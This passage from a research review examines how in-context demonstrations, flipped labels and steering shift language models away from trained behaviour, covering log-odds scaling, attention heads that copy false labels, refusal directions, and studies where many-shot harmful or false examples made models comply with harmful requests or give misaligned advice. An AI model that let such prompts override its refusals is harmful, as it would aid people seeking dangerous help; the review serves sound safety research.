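One intermediate formula in the paper has a minus sign before the log-odds, apparently because part of the derivation defines σ the other way round. With the usual definition, given above, higher log-odds mean a higher probability of following the concept.

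Suppose there is no steering (m = 0), with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log-odds are −6 + √N. Without demonstrations, the model follows the concept about once in 400 cases. After 16 demonstrations, the log-odds are −2 and the probability is 0.12. The probability reaches 0.5 at 36 demonstrations and 0.88 at 64.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point N*, the number of demonstrations at which the target concept becomes the more probable one:

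```
N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))
```

In the example the exponent is 2, so doubling the prior's log-odds to b = −12 raises the crossover fourfold, from 36 to 144. If a = 2, steering toward the concept with m = 1 lowers the crossover from 36 to 16, and steering away from it with m = −1 raises it to 64. A small change in the prior can therefore change behavior substantially when a prompt is already close to the crossover.

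### How well the formula fits

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The demonstrations gave the answers expected from someone who was psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with up to 128 demonstrations. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and set of questions, then predicted the model's behavior at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

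The same formula also fit flipped labels, with a correlation of 0.96, in a test where the prompt rotated the three labels for financial news (positive, neutral and negative). The switch was slower with flipped labels than with personas, which in the formula would mean a lower b, a lower γ or a higher α. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, began to match the personas after only a few demonstrations, and the correlation was again 0.98. For traits that models already lean toward, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

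These correlations are a weaker test of the formula than they appear. Most of the steering strengths left out of each fit lay between strengths that were included, and every fit included all the numbers of demonstrations. The test therefore shows that the formula can interpolate between steering strengths, but not that it can predict the effect of 128 demonstrations from the effect of the first 16. At high steering strengths, the answers moved toward 50 percent however many demonstrations the prompt contained, and steering had no clear effect in one further model, phi-4-mini.

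The formula also describes average probabilities, which Bigelow and colleagues computed from 100 randomly drawn prompts for each number of demonstrations. If each prompt flipped the model abruptly, but after a different number of demonstrations, the average would still be a smooth curve. A good fit is therefore compatible with both gradual changes in belief and sudden switching, and the average can't be used to predict when the model will switch in a particular conversation.

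The fit also does not establish that models follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared a Bayesian curve with three curves that have no Bayesian basis. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all four had nearly the same average error, between 0.160 and 0.168 on a normalized scale. In small models trained on artificial text, however, the Bayesian curve was the most accurate at predicting the rest of a learning curve from its first 5 percent. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian reading is compatible with model behavior, but do not claim to have proved it.

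Their comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B is more directly about safety. According to the fitted curves, instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior but not the model's capacity to learn it from demonstrations. In the notation above, training reduced b and left γ largely unchanged, so it delayed the crossover without preventing it. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' 2024 finding that compliance grows as a power law in the number of harmful demonstrations. However, the result comes from only one pair of models, and the split between prior and learning depends on a curve that fits no better than the alternatives.

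In both studies, the demonstrations showed the same behavior that the researchers then measured. The formula has no term linking one concept to another, so it can describe how 32 flipped labels change the labeling of the next review, but not whether they also change b for harmful requests.

### When an altered rule should spread

A Bayesian learner can generalize across tasks if its hypotheses apply to more than one task. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe hierarchical models from cognitive science in which the learner estimates its prior from data. The learner infers the rule for the current task and also an over-hypothesis, which is a belief about what kinds of rules to expect in general. For example, someone who opens three bags of marbles and finds that each holds a single color will expect the marbles in a fourth bag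 to match each other too, whatever their color.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how this applies to altered rules. Suppose a model considers three hypotheses about a prompt: everything is normal (prior 0.98), only this task is reversed (0.019), or everything is reversed (0.001). A flipped example has a probability of 0.1 if everything is normal, since people make mistakes, and 0.9 under either reversal hypothesis. Every flipped example then multiplies the odds of each reversal hypothesis against the normal one by nine.

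| Evidence in the prompt | Everything normal | Only this task reversed | Everything reversed | Chance of a reversed answer on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 flipped example | 84.5% | 14.7% | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| 2 flipped examples | 37.7% | 59.2% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 4 flipped examples | 0.7% | 94.3% | 5.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 flipped, then a normal answer on a second task | 0.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | 10.5% |
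| 4 flipped, then a reversed answer on a second task | 0.5% | 67.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |

Four flipped examples raise the probability of "everything reversed" from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. A hundred more would leave it there, because both reversal hypotheses predict them equally well and the ratio between the two stays at its starting value of 19 to 1. Xie and colleagues' proof has to exclude this failure of distinguishability. The same ceiling applies if later examples count for less, as in the formula with N^(1−α), because they still favor neither hypothesis over the other.

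Evidence from a second task is far more informative. If the prompt also contains one geography question with a normal answer, the ratio rises from 19:1 to 171:1 in favor of "only this task reversed", and the chance of a reversed answer elsewhere falls almost to its starting value. If the geography answer is reversed too, the ratio drops to about 2:1 and the chance of a reversed answer on a third task rises to 36 percent. Under the general-discount hypothesis, both the number and the variety of altered rules should increase spread. In this calculation, variety accounts for most of the increase, and number soon stops mattering.

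When the examples support two rules equally well, the prior determines which one the model follows, and models do seem to behave this way. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes prompts that redefine the minus sign. After two examples in which it meant addition, such as 7 − 4 = 11, all the leading models tested answered 11 to 8 − 3. When the examples fitted more than one rule, the models disagreed. Asked for 15 − 8, some answered 23, which is the sum, and others 70, which is ten times the difference. More examples that fitted both rules would not have shown which one was meant.

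One of the three hypotheses, "everything reversed", is ambiguous about refusals. It could mean that all answers are reversed, including the response to a dangerous request, or that all factual answers are wrong while refusals stay the same. Flipped labels, false sums and reversed geography are equally likely under both readings, so even a very varied prompt made up of such examples cannot show which is right. How far refusals weaken would then depend on how closely training has tied false answers to harmful ones. Only evidence about refusals, such as an earlier dangerous request that the model declined or answered, could change the relative probability of the two readings.

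The 5 percent ceiling is the share of the prior probability of a reversal that belongs to "everything reversed" (0.001 out of 0.020). Nobody has measured this share in a language model. If the two hypotheses had started out equally probable, four flipped reviews would have raised the probability of "everything reversed" to almost 50 percent. An experiment could estimate the share by comparing the effect of many examples from one altered task with that of the same number spread over several. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a suitable design for prediction problems. Each prompt contains several earlier tasks and a target task that share a hidden cause, and the benchmark is a Bayesian model that must infer this cause from the earlier tasks. To test for spread to safety behavior, the target task would be a harmful request.

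### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

The calculation assumes that a model updates correctly, and there is good evidence that models often do not. If a model updates correctly, the order of independent examples from the same source should not matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A model that fills in missing data points from its own predictions learns nothing new, so its forecast should stay the same on average. In Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the forecasts held steady over short runs in some settings but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

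Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, draw a milder conclusion. They treat sensitivity to order as an error that measurably reduces predictive accuracy, and trace it to the positional encoding, the part of a model that marks each token's position. The predictions they studied were closer to a Bayesian forecast than to one that copies the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples. I find this more useful than a yes-or-no verdict, since an approximation can be poor in one respect and still good enough to predict a learning curve. But because order affects the predictions, an experiment on spread should vary the order of its demonstrations.

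Models also give more weight to recent evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed small open models a sequence of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating matched the general shape of the models' predictions, but a version that gave gradually less weight to older flips matched better. In other tests, the models started with a bias toward heads. A stated bias such as "heads 20 percent of the time" had little effect on models without instruction tuning, although their predictions did change in response to actual examples.

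If earlier demonstrations are gradually forgotten, their total weight levels off, whereas under the power law in the formula, γN^(1−α), it grows without limit. For example, if each demonstration counts only 0.9 times as much as the one after it, an endless series counts for no more than ten fresh demonstrations. With forgetting, a model with a strong enough prior might never reach the crossover. The two patterns can look alike over a short prompt, so an experiment needs long prompts to tell which applies.

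*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how durable such beliefs are. The study gave nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters evidence about a biased coin, then added new flips and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many new flips the earlier evidence was worth. For an ideal reasoner, 64 flips are worth 64 whether the prompt lists them individually or gives only the totals. Across the two questions used to elicit the estimate, the models treated a list as worth 20 to 53 flips and a summary as worth 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer to 64. When Llama-3.1-8B simply continued the sequence, a list of 64 flips was worth only 17, and lists longer than 32 were worth hardly more than a list of 32. This fits forgetting better than unlimited growth in the weight of the evidence.

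Two prompts can therefore produce the same answer but leave the model in different states. A model may be just as likely to write "negative" after 32 reviews with flipped labels as after a sentence that swaps the labels, yet a few normal examples may restore its usual behavior in only one of these cases. In an extreme case, a single ordinary sentence undid Goworek and Dubossarsky's redefinitions of words. A study of spread should also record how quickly the altered rule fades.

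Li and colleagues agree with Bigelow and colleagues that a steering vector applied throughout the prompt shifts the log-odds by a constant amount. When Li and colleagues added the vector only once, at the end of the evidence, 16 new flips removed most of its effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different design, the effect lasted about as well as that of real evidence. They suggest that models estimate the evidence again from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a running count.

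If that is right, writing the evidence out should help, and it did. When three of the models reasoned first and noted down the counts, 64 flips had the effect of 58 to 67 in either format. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar contrast in an animal guessing game and a simulated laboratory that classifies invented proteins. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. When they reasoned, they computed the exact probabilities if a formula existed, and with the ability to run code they came close even when none did. In the laboratory, however, the prompt listed the possible answers. A page of flipped reviews does not list possibilities such as "the flip applies only to this task" and "the flip applies to everything", so better arithmetic might not help a model that never thinks of them.

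The account also does not easily explain GPT-4's results on false sums, where errors became less common between 32 and 128 examples and then rose again. With only two hypotheses and a positive γ, more evidence for "this text contains false sums" can never make a false answer less likely. Forgetting could explain why the error rate stayed below 40 percent, but not why it dipped. A third hypothesis might produce a dip, for instance if a long list of mistakes began to look like an exercise in which the reader should supply the right answer. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* proposes that too many examples can reverse the gain from the first few, but this would not explain the second rise. The dip is weak evidence against the Bayesian account because chance could explain part of it. Adding a hypothesis just to fit the dip would give the account little support.

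Treating every concept as a choice between two options is a more serious limitation for studying spread. The derivation assumes that the directions for different concepts barely overlap, so that steering a model along one does not affect the others. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks many concepts at once while a model reads a story, found that steering toward sadness also changed the model's belief about anger. If the directions for "false" and "harmful" overlap in a similar way, an altered rule could weaken refusals even though the model has not inferred what else in the prompt is reversed. The ceiling in the three-hypothesis calculation would not apply to this kind of spread, which could keep increasing with more flipped examples of a single task.

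## What happens inside the network when context overrides training

The parts of a network that make it follow false examples may overlap with the parts that produce refusals. Researchers can look for this overlap in open models, where they can read the numbers the model computes for each token, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

A transformer usually has a few dozen layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks process what is in the token's list. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. So if a model writes "negative" after a positive review, some attention head must have brought in information from the demonstrations that favors "negative", and it should be possible to find out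 which head and in which layer.

### Late heads that copy false labels

The simplest copying component is the induction head. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head finds the earlier A and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Exact matching can't explain how a model follows flipped labels, because the last review in the prompt is new. A head would have to find earlier reviews of the same kind and copy the label that followed them.

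Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found attention heads that do this. They prompted eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters with examples from 14 classification datasets, using either correct or systematically swapped labels. They then applied each model's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, which shows roughly what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and swapped labels, but it diverged at a "critical layer". In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

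With swapped labels, GPT-J scored 37.4 percent on average. Zeroing everything after layer 16 raised the score to 47.7 percent. Zeroing only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6 percent, while zeroing only the late feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0 percent. In this model, then, most of the loss from the late layers came from their attention heads.

These results only partly support the idea that the model works out the correct answer and then overwrites it. GPT-J scored 65.5 percent with correct labels, so cutting off the late layers recovered little more than a third of the loss. In GPT-NeoX, the largest model, the same cut recovered less than one percentage point. The early answers also depended on the label words. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" on movie reviews, the early layers no longer did better than chance after incorrect demonstrations.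 The early layers seem to hold the prior for the label words, before the demonstrations have had much effect.

Halawi and colleagues found the responsible heads using a toy task in which, for example, vegetables are labeled as sports. For the input "beet", these heads attend to the word "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and make "sport" more likely. Removing the five strongest such heads from GPT-J, about 1 percent of its heads, closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels on the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads did very little. The same few heads copy false labels in many tasks, but each task's prompt contained its own false labels, so the result does not show that the heads carry an error into a task whose prompt has no false labels.

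### A lookup table made from the demonstrations

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced the path from demonstration to answer in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one sentence or label and moved activations from one to the other, to see how much of the difference in the answer each component carried. In Qwen3-4B the process runs as follows:

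1. About twenty heads in the middle layers look back from each label to the sentence before it. They write the sentence's class, such as "favorable", into the label's residual stream. Each label now works like an entry in a lookup table, with the class as its key and the label itself as its value.
2. After the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers look for entries whose key matches the new sentence's class, and copy their values.
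3. A signal from the early layers opens this lookup if a label has occurred more than once. Otherwise the copying heads put their attention on the first token of the prompt and favor no label.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push down whichever label came last, which would otherwise have too much influence.
5. The final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next word.

Gao and Gao then wrote the same twelve-example prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the two labels swapped. To score each prompt, they took the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations imply and subtracted that of the other label. Half the sum of the two scores measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the influence of the words' ordinary meaning. The table gives the results for four pretrained-only versions of Qwen3.

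| Parameters | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Pull of demonstrations | Pull of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

With flipped labels, the smallest model splits its probability evenly between the flipped and ordinary answers, while the largest gives the flipped answer almost three times the probability of the ordinary one. The influence of training and the influence of the demonstrations both grow with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster. This fits the suggestion that larger models have stronger priors and also learn better from the prompt. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both influences were about 2.5 times as strong as in the base model, and their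 ratio hardly changed.

The influence of word meaning comes mostly from outside the lookup, largely through feed-forward blocks. When labels are flipped, the trained association stays active and competes with the copied label. This favors the task-only hypothesis. A question about weapons doesn't match any key in a table of restaurant reviews, so the lookup should contribute little to the answer.

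One component could still lead a model to discount its training more generally. Besides the heads that suppress the latest label, Gao and Gao found heads that suppress the influence of word meaning. The combined effect of the latter rose with model size, from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. If these heads also suppress other trained responses, flipped labels might weaken those responses as well as the meaning of "positive". This possibility remains open because the experiments measured only the label words, in prompts with at most twelve demonstrations.

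### Signals that carry a rule

Arithmetic requires more than copying, since the next answer may not appear in the prompt. Gao and Gao credit Hendel et al. and Todd et al. with discovering in 2023 that a few attention heads can summarize the task in the demonstrations and pass this summary to the final token. Researchers call the summary a task vector or function vector.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, looked for something similar in sums that are all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5. Unlike the random false sums in the GPT-4 test, these follow a rule that a model can learn. All six models in the study, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned it and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect after eight examples.

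The researchers then examined Gemma-2 9B. On their account, the early layers compute the ordinary sum, and one group of heads detects the discrepancy at each false answer. Six heads in later layers carry the correction, in effect "add one", to the final equals sign, where heads in the last two layers help to produce the answer. To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' output with their output after ordinary sums. Before the change, the model followed the altered rule in 86 percent of cases after 16 examples. Afterward it gave the ordinary sum every time, so ordinary addition had evidently remained intact. Replacing the output of six random heads made little difference.

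Each head supplied only part of the rule. One made the next higher digit more likely, another made the original digit less likely, and a third favored all larger digits. When Ye and colleagues added the output of these six heads and three weaker ones to a prompt that only repeats digits, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", the model shifted toward 4. The signal can therefore alter a task other than addition, but in this experiment the researchers inserted it by hand. The same mechanism also operates in base-8 addition and in multiple-choice questions with shifted answers, but those prompts included examples of the new rule. These results don't show whether the heads would produce the "add one" signal for an unrelated question without such examples.

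Altered rules also do not all use the same attention heads. In Llama-2 7B, the heads that carry "add one" are in the last few layers and do not overlap with the function-vector heads that Todd's group found before layer 20. Wang and colleagues tested small transformers, state-space models and hybrids, and found little overlap between the heads most important for recalling stored knowledge and those most important for using the context.

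### A dial between context and memory

Different heads could still depend on a common signal about which source to follow. The general-discount hypothesis needs such a signal, and *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) identifies a candidate. The researchers gave models a false statement ("Paris is in England"), a question ("Where is Paris?") and an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it. They counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions.

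After fine-tuning on this task, Llama-3.1 8B got 95 percent of the items right. Minder and colleagues swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the instruction, and found that the model takes in the instruction in layers 12 to 16. They learned a single direction in activation space at layer 16. When they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position along this direction to a fixed value for "context" or "memory", the model still got 83 percent right. The same direction worked in the version without this fine-tuning, which reached 73 percent. It also carried over to arithmetic, where a model given "5 = 9" and the expression (5+1)/2 should answer 5 if it follows the context and 3 if it ignores it. They found corresponding directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, and suggest that this may be a fundamental mechanism for choosing between context and memory.

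Later work extends this result but makes it less likely that a single direction controls whether models follow context or memory in every setting. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, computed a direction from the average difference between activations for a question alone and for the same question after a false passage. Steering along it changed which source four models followed, including on datasets not used to compute it. On one set of conflicts, steering raised the share of answers from memory in Llama-3.1 8B from 15.8 to 83.9 percent, but on another it raised the share only from 35.7 to 38.9 percent. It raised the same model's score on questions with retrieved documents from 62 to 82 percent, but raised its scores on two tests of rule-following by less than two points.

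Much of this direction may reflect only the presence of a passage before the question. Lou and colleagues also computed directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory or were irrelevant. These directions were very similar to the original, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. They steered the models less strongly, but still produced most of the effect on the dataset where it was largest.

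Steering also cannot show that a model uses a direction when nobody interferes. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tested this by varying how authoritative a false claim sounded. One prompt stated that grass is definitely purple and another reported it as an unverified rumor, and models followed the confident version more often. The researchers then swapped the two prompts' naturally occurring values along an "authority" direction. They added together the share of the gap closed by swaps in each direction, so a complete exchange would score 200 percent. A Qwen model scored 68 percent, Llama 56 percent and OLMo 30 percent. On average, a swap in the Qwen model moved its choices by about a third of the gap.

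The directions themselves transferred poorly. A direction learned on questions about colors closed 9 percent of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57 percent for one learned on the material questions. Shih and colleagues closed 68 percent when they kept the material direction but inserted values from the color questions. Models may encode authority with comparable strength in both tasks but along different directions. In another pair of tasks, about states and countries, a direction learned on one task distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other, but changing activations along it at a single layer had little effect on the answers.

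*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a more serious failure, in which a direction learned from prompts that presented information as an agent's memory reduced reliance on that information in such prompts but increased it in prompts that gave the information as direct context. If a model has many local mechanisms for weighing context against training, rather than a single general one, a false label does not necessarily make it rely less on everything it learned in training.

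### What refusal shares with other behavior

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a direction in a model's activations also largely controls whether it refuses. They found this direction by taking the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer when the researchers removed this direction from their activations. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. These results raised the worry that one internal change could disable a model's safety behavior across many kinds of request.

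Later studies found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds distinct directions for them. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of typical harmful requests, but models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of requests they refuse for non-safety reasons. *Minionese* (2026) cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. Even when an attack in the prompt suppressed the refusal, the model's activations could still mark the request as harmful.

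One could test whether altered rules affect safety behavior through this mechanism by steering a model along the direction that separates reliance on context from reliance on memory, then counting refusals. No such test appears to have been published. Minder et al. and Lou et al. measured whether models gave the answer from the context, used documents or followed formatting rules, not whether they declined dangerous requests.

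Two findings make it plausible that a model's handling of facts overlaps with its safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusing because of harm and declining for lack of knowledge partly share a direction. An altered rule that disturbed a model's certainty about facts might therefore also affect safety refusals, but the overlap alone does not show whether it would strengthen or weaken them. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that some attention heads involved in hallucination, the confident statement of false information, are also involved in refusal. Altering 20 shared heads made the model comply with harmful requests more often. This is the closest evidence for shared parts, but the researchers changed the heads directly and did not show that false statements in a prompt have the same effect.

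### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

A model could stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but the distinction affects its answer less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Although the fine-tuning data were harmless, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. The study examined changes to a model's weights and did not test demonstrations or altered rules in a prompt.

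The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the original models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer begins. Retraining the probes for each version would have shown only that the information was still somewhere in the network.

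At the end of the request, the frozen probes worked as well as ever. In every version, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one at least 99.8 percent of the time. Just before the answer, however, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 percent of the original separation between the two groups, compared with 87 percent in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed where they were. The more compliance had risen, the less separation remained (rank correlation −0.87).

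Some of this change is unrelated to harm. A control probe for request length also lost separation just before the answer, though it tracked the refusals much less closely. Cao and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect information in the activations that the model doesn't use, so their result does not prove that the drift causes the compliance.

The study nevertheless suggests a way to test how altered rules affect refusals. If flipped labels weakened refusals in the same way, the model's activations would still separate a dangerous request from harmless ones at the request's last token, but less clearly just before the answer. If the labels had confused the model about what the request meant, the separation should already be smaller at the request. Zhao and colleagues' finding about attacks in the prompt fits the first pattern, but those attacks usually target refusals directly,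 and flipped restaurant reviews do not.

### Opposite day

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how a prompt can reorganize a model's internal distinctions. The researchers mainly studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They paired each question with both answers and recorded the model's activations as it processed the answer token. This let them study how the model represents false answers it would not normally give.

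They fitted a probe on 90 percent of the questions to tell true answers from false ones, without any earlier conversation, and kept the rest for testing. They summarized the results in a margin score, where φ is the probe's score for how factual an answer looks:

```
margin = Σ [ φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer) ]
```

Suppose the probe scores two answers to whether sound travels through a vacuum, giving 2 to "no" and −3 to "yes". The question then adds the difference, 5, to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 1.5, the question adds −2.5 instead. If the total is negative, false answers now lie on the side where true ones used to be.

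In the opposite-day conversation, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. The model agrees, and two example questions with false answers follow, including one that says the earth is larger than the sun. The margin shrank sharply after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 percent without the conversation to 11.8 percent after it. A direction fitted to yes/no questions about ethics also reversed. The same reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

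The instruction covered all queries, so a model that reverses its answers to both science and ethics questions is applying the rule within its stated scope. To test for spread, the prompt would have to reverse only the answers to science questions and leave ethics unmentioned. The experiment also did not measure refusals.

The probes may track the expected answer rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that post-training rewards factual answers, so the two are normally the same, and a probe fitted on ordinary questions cannot distinguish them. On opposite day, the expected answer is the false one, so the output of a probe that tracks expected answers would reverse even if the model's representation of the facts had not changed.

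For their other experiments, the researchers therefore included opposite-day versions of the questions in the probe's training data, so that it had to find a direction that still works when the answers are explicitly reversed. They then replayed longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Neither conversation includes an instruction to reverse answers. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

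| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The internal margin followed a similar pattern. It became negative for questions on the conversation's topic, even with the more robust probe, while it stayed roughly the same for general facts. A general discount should have lowered the science scores too, but they fell by only four points. The drop on identity questions after the chakras conversation is larger, but that conversation had given the model a new identity, in which it called itself a god.

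The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could read factuality reliably, and persisted from there on. Halawi and colleagues' results might lead one to expect it only in late layers, but the two studies are not directly comparable. Lampinen and colleagues read activations at an answer already in the text, whereas Halawi and colleagues decoded the answer the model was about to give.

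Several follow-up tests support the character hypothesis. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations switched depending on which side was speaking. When the model criticized its own claims about chakras in a final exchange, its representations moved partway back toward the facts. Explicit fiction changed the representations far less than the conversations did. They hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a conscious language model. The conversations presented the claims as the model's own, whereas writing a story does not commit the model to the claims in it. The conversations had a similar effect whether the model produced them itself or the researchers replayed them from elsewhere.

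The same intervention can also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The researchers found a direction that pushed the model toward "yes" on chakra questions when there was no earlier text, but toward "no" after the chakras conversation. This result counts against the log-odds formula's assumption that steering adds a constant amount whatever the prompt contains.

Representations changed more in larger models. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the long conversations with the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. The 12-billion version showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. This matches Gao and Gao's comparison, in which demonstrations influenced larger models more, but the smallest model may have been worse at following a long conversation. Its stable representations would then reflect weak understanding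 of the conversation rather than firmer knowledge of the facts.

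## From false answers to misaligned advice on unrelated questions

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a long conversation about chakras changed Gemma's answers about chakras but hardly affected its answers about science. The result can be different for open questions that ask for advice or an opinion. Liu and colleagues filled a prompt with eight common misconceptions, each written as a question with a false answer, and then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a harmless, unrelated question. Of its coherent answers, 16.3 percent were harmful or hostile. When the same false answers appeared as excerpts from documents, the share was 0.8 percent, and with no context it was zero. This is the closest published test of whether false statements alone can change a model's wider behavior.

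### Same answers, different framing

In the demonstration version, each example pairs a user's question with a bad answer, and the prompt ends with a new question and an empty space for the response. This is continuation framing, which presents the text as behavior for the model to continue. The document version keeps the answers word for word and in the same order, but drops the users' questions and presents the text as evidence, in the form of snippets to consult.

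The new question comes from the study's set of 64, which ranges from wishes and philosophy to quick money and medical safety. Claude Opus 4.8 judges the answers, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) traces both thresholds to Betley and colleagues' original experiments with models fine-tuned on insecure code.

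Besides misconceptions, Liu and colleagues used examples of risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For these two subjects, they drew ten sets of eight examples and asked all 64 questions after each set, which gave 640 answers per condition. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Content of the examples | Questions | Demonstrations | Documents |
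|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | All 64 | 16.3 | 0.8 |
| Risky finance | All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Risky finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4 | 1.4 |

The 35 unrelated questions exclude anything that touches on money, physical danger, medicine, illegality or people in acute distress. Liu and colleagues chose them by wording alone, without looking at the model's answers. The effect barely shrank on these questions, though it should have largely disappeared if the reckless advice had stayed within its subject. Misaligned answers became more common on 21 of the 35 questions after financial advice and on 22 after sports advice, so a few odd questions do not explain the result. It also held with 35 new questions and four different prompt layouts.

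There is less evidence on false beliefs. It comes from one set of eight misconceptions, with four answers to each question, so the result may partly depend on which misconceptions the researchers picked. The 16.3 percent is a share of the 251 answers that passed the coherence filter, whereas the totals for finance and sports include the answers that were filtered out. Counting all 256 answers lowers it only to 16.0 percent.

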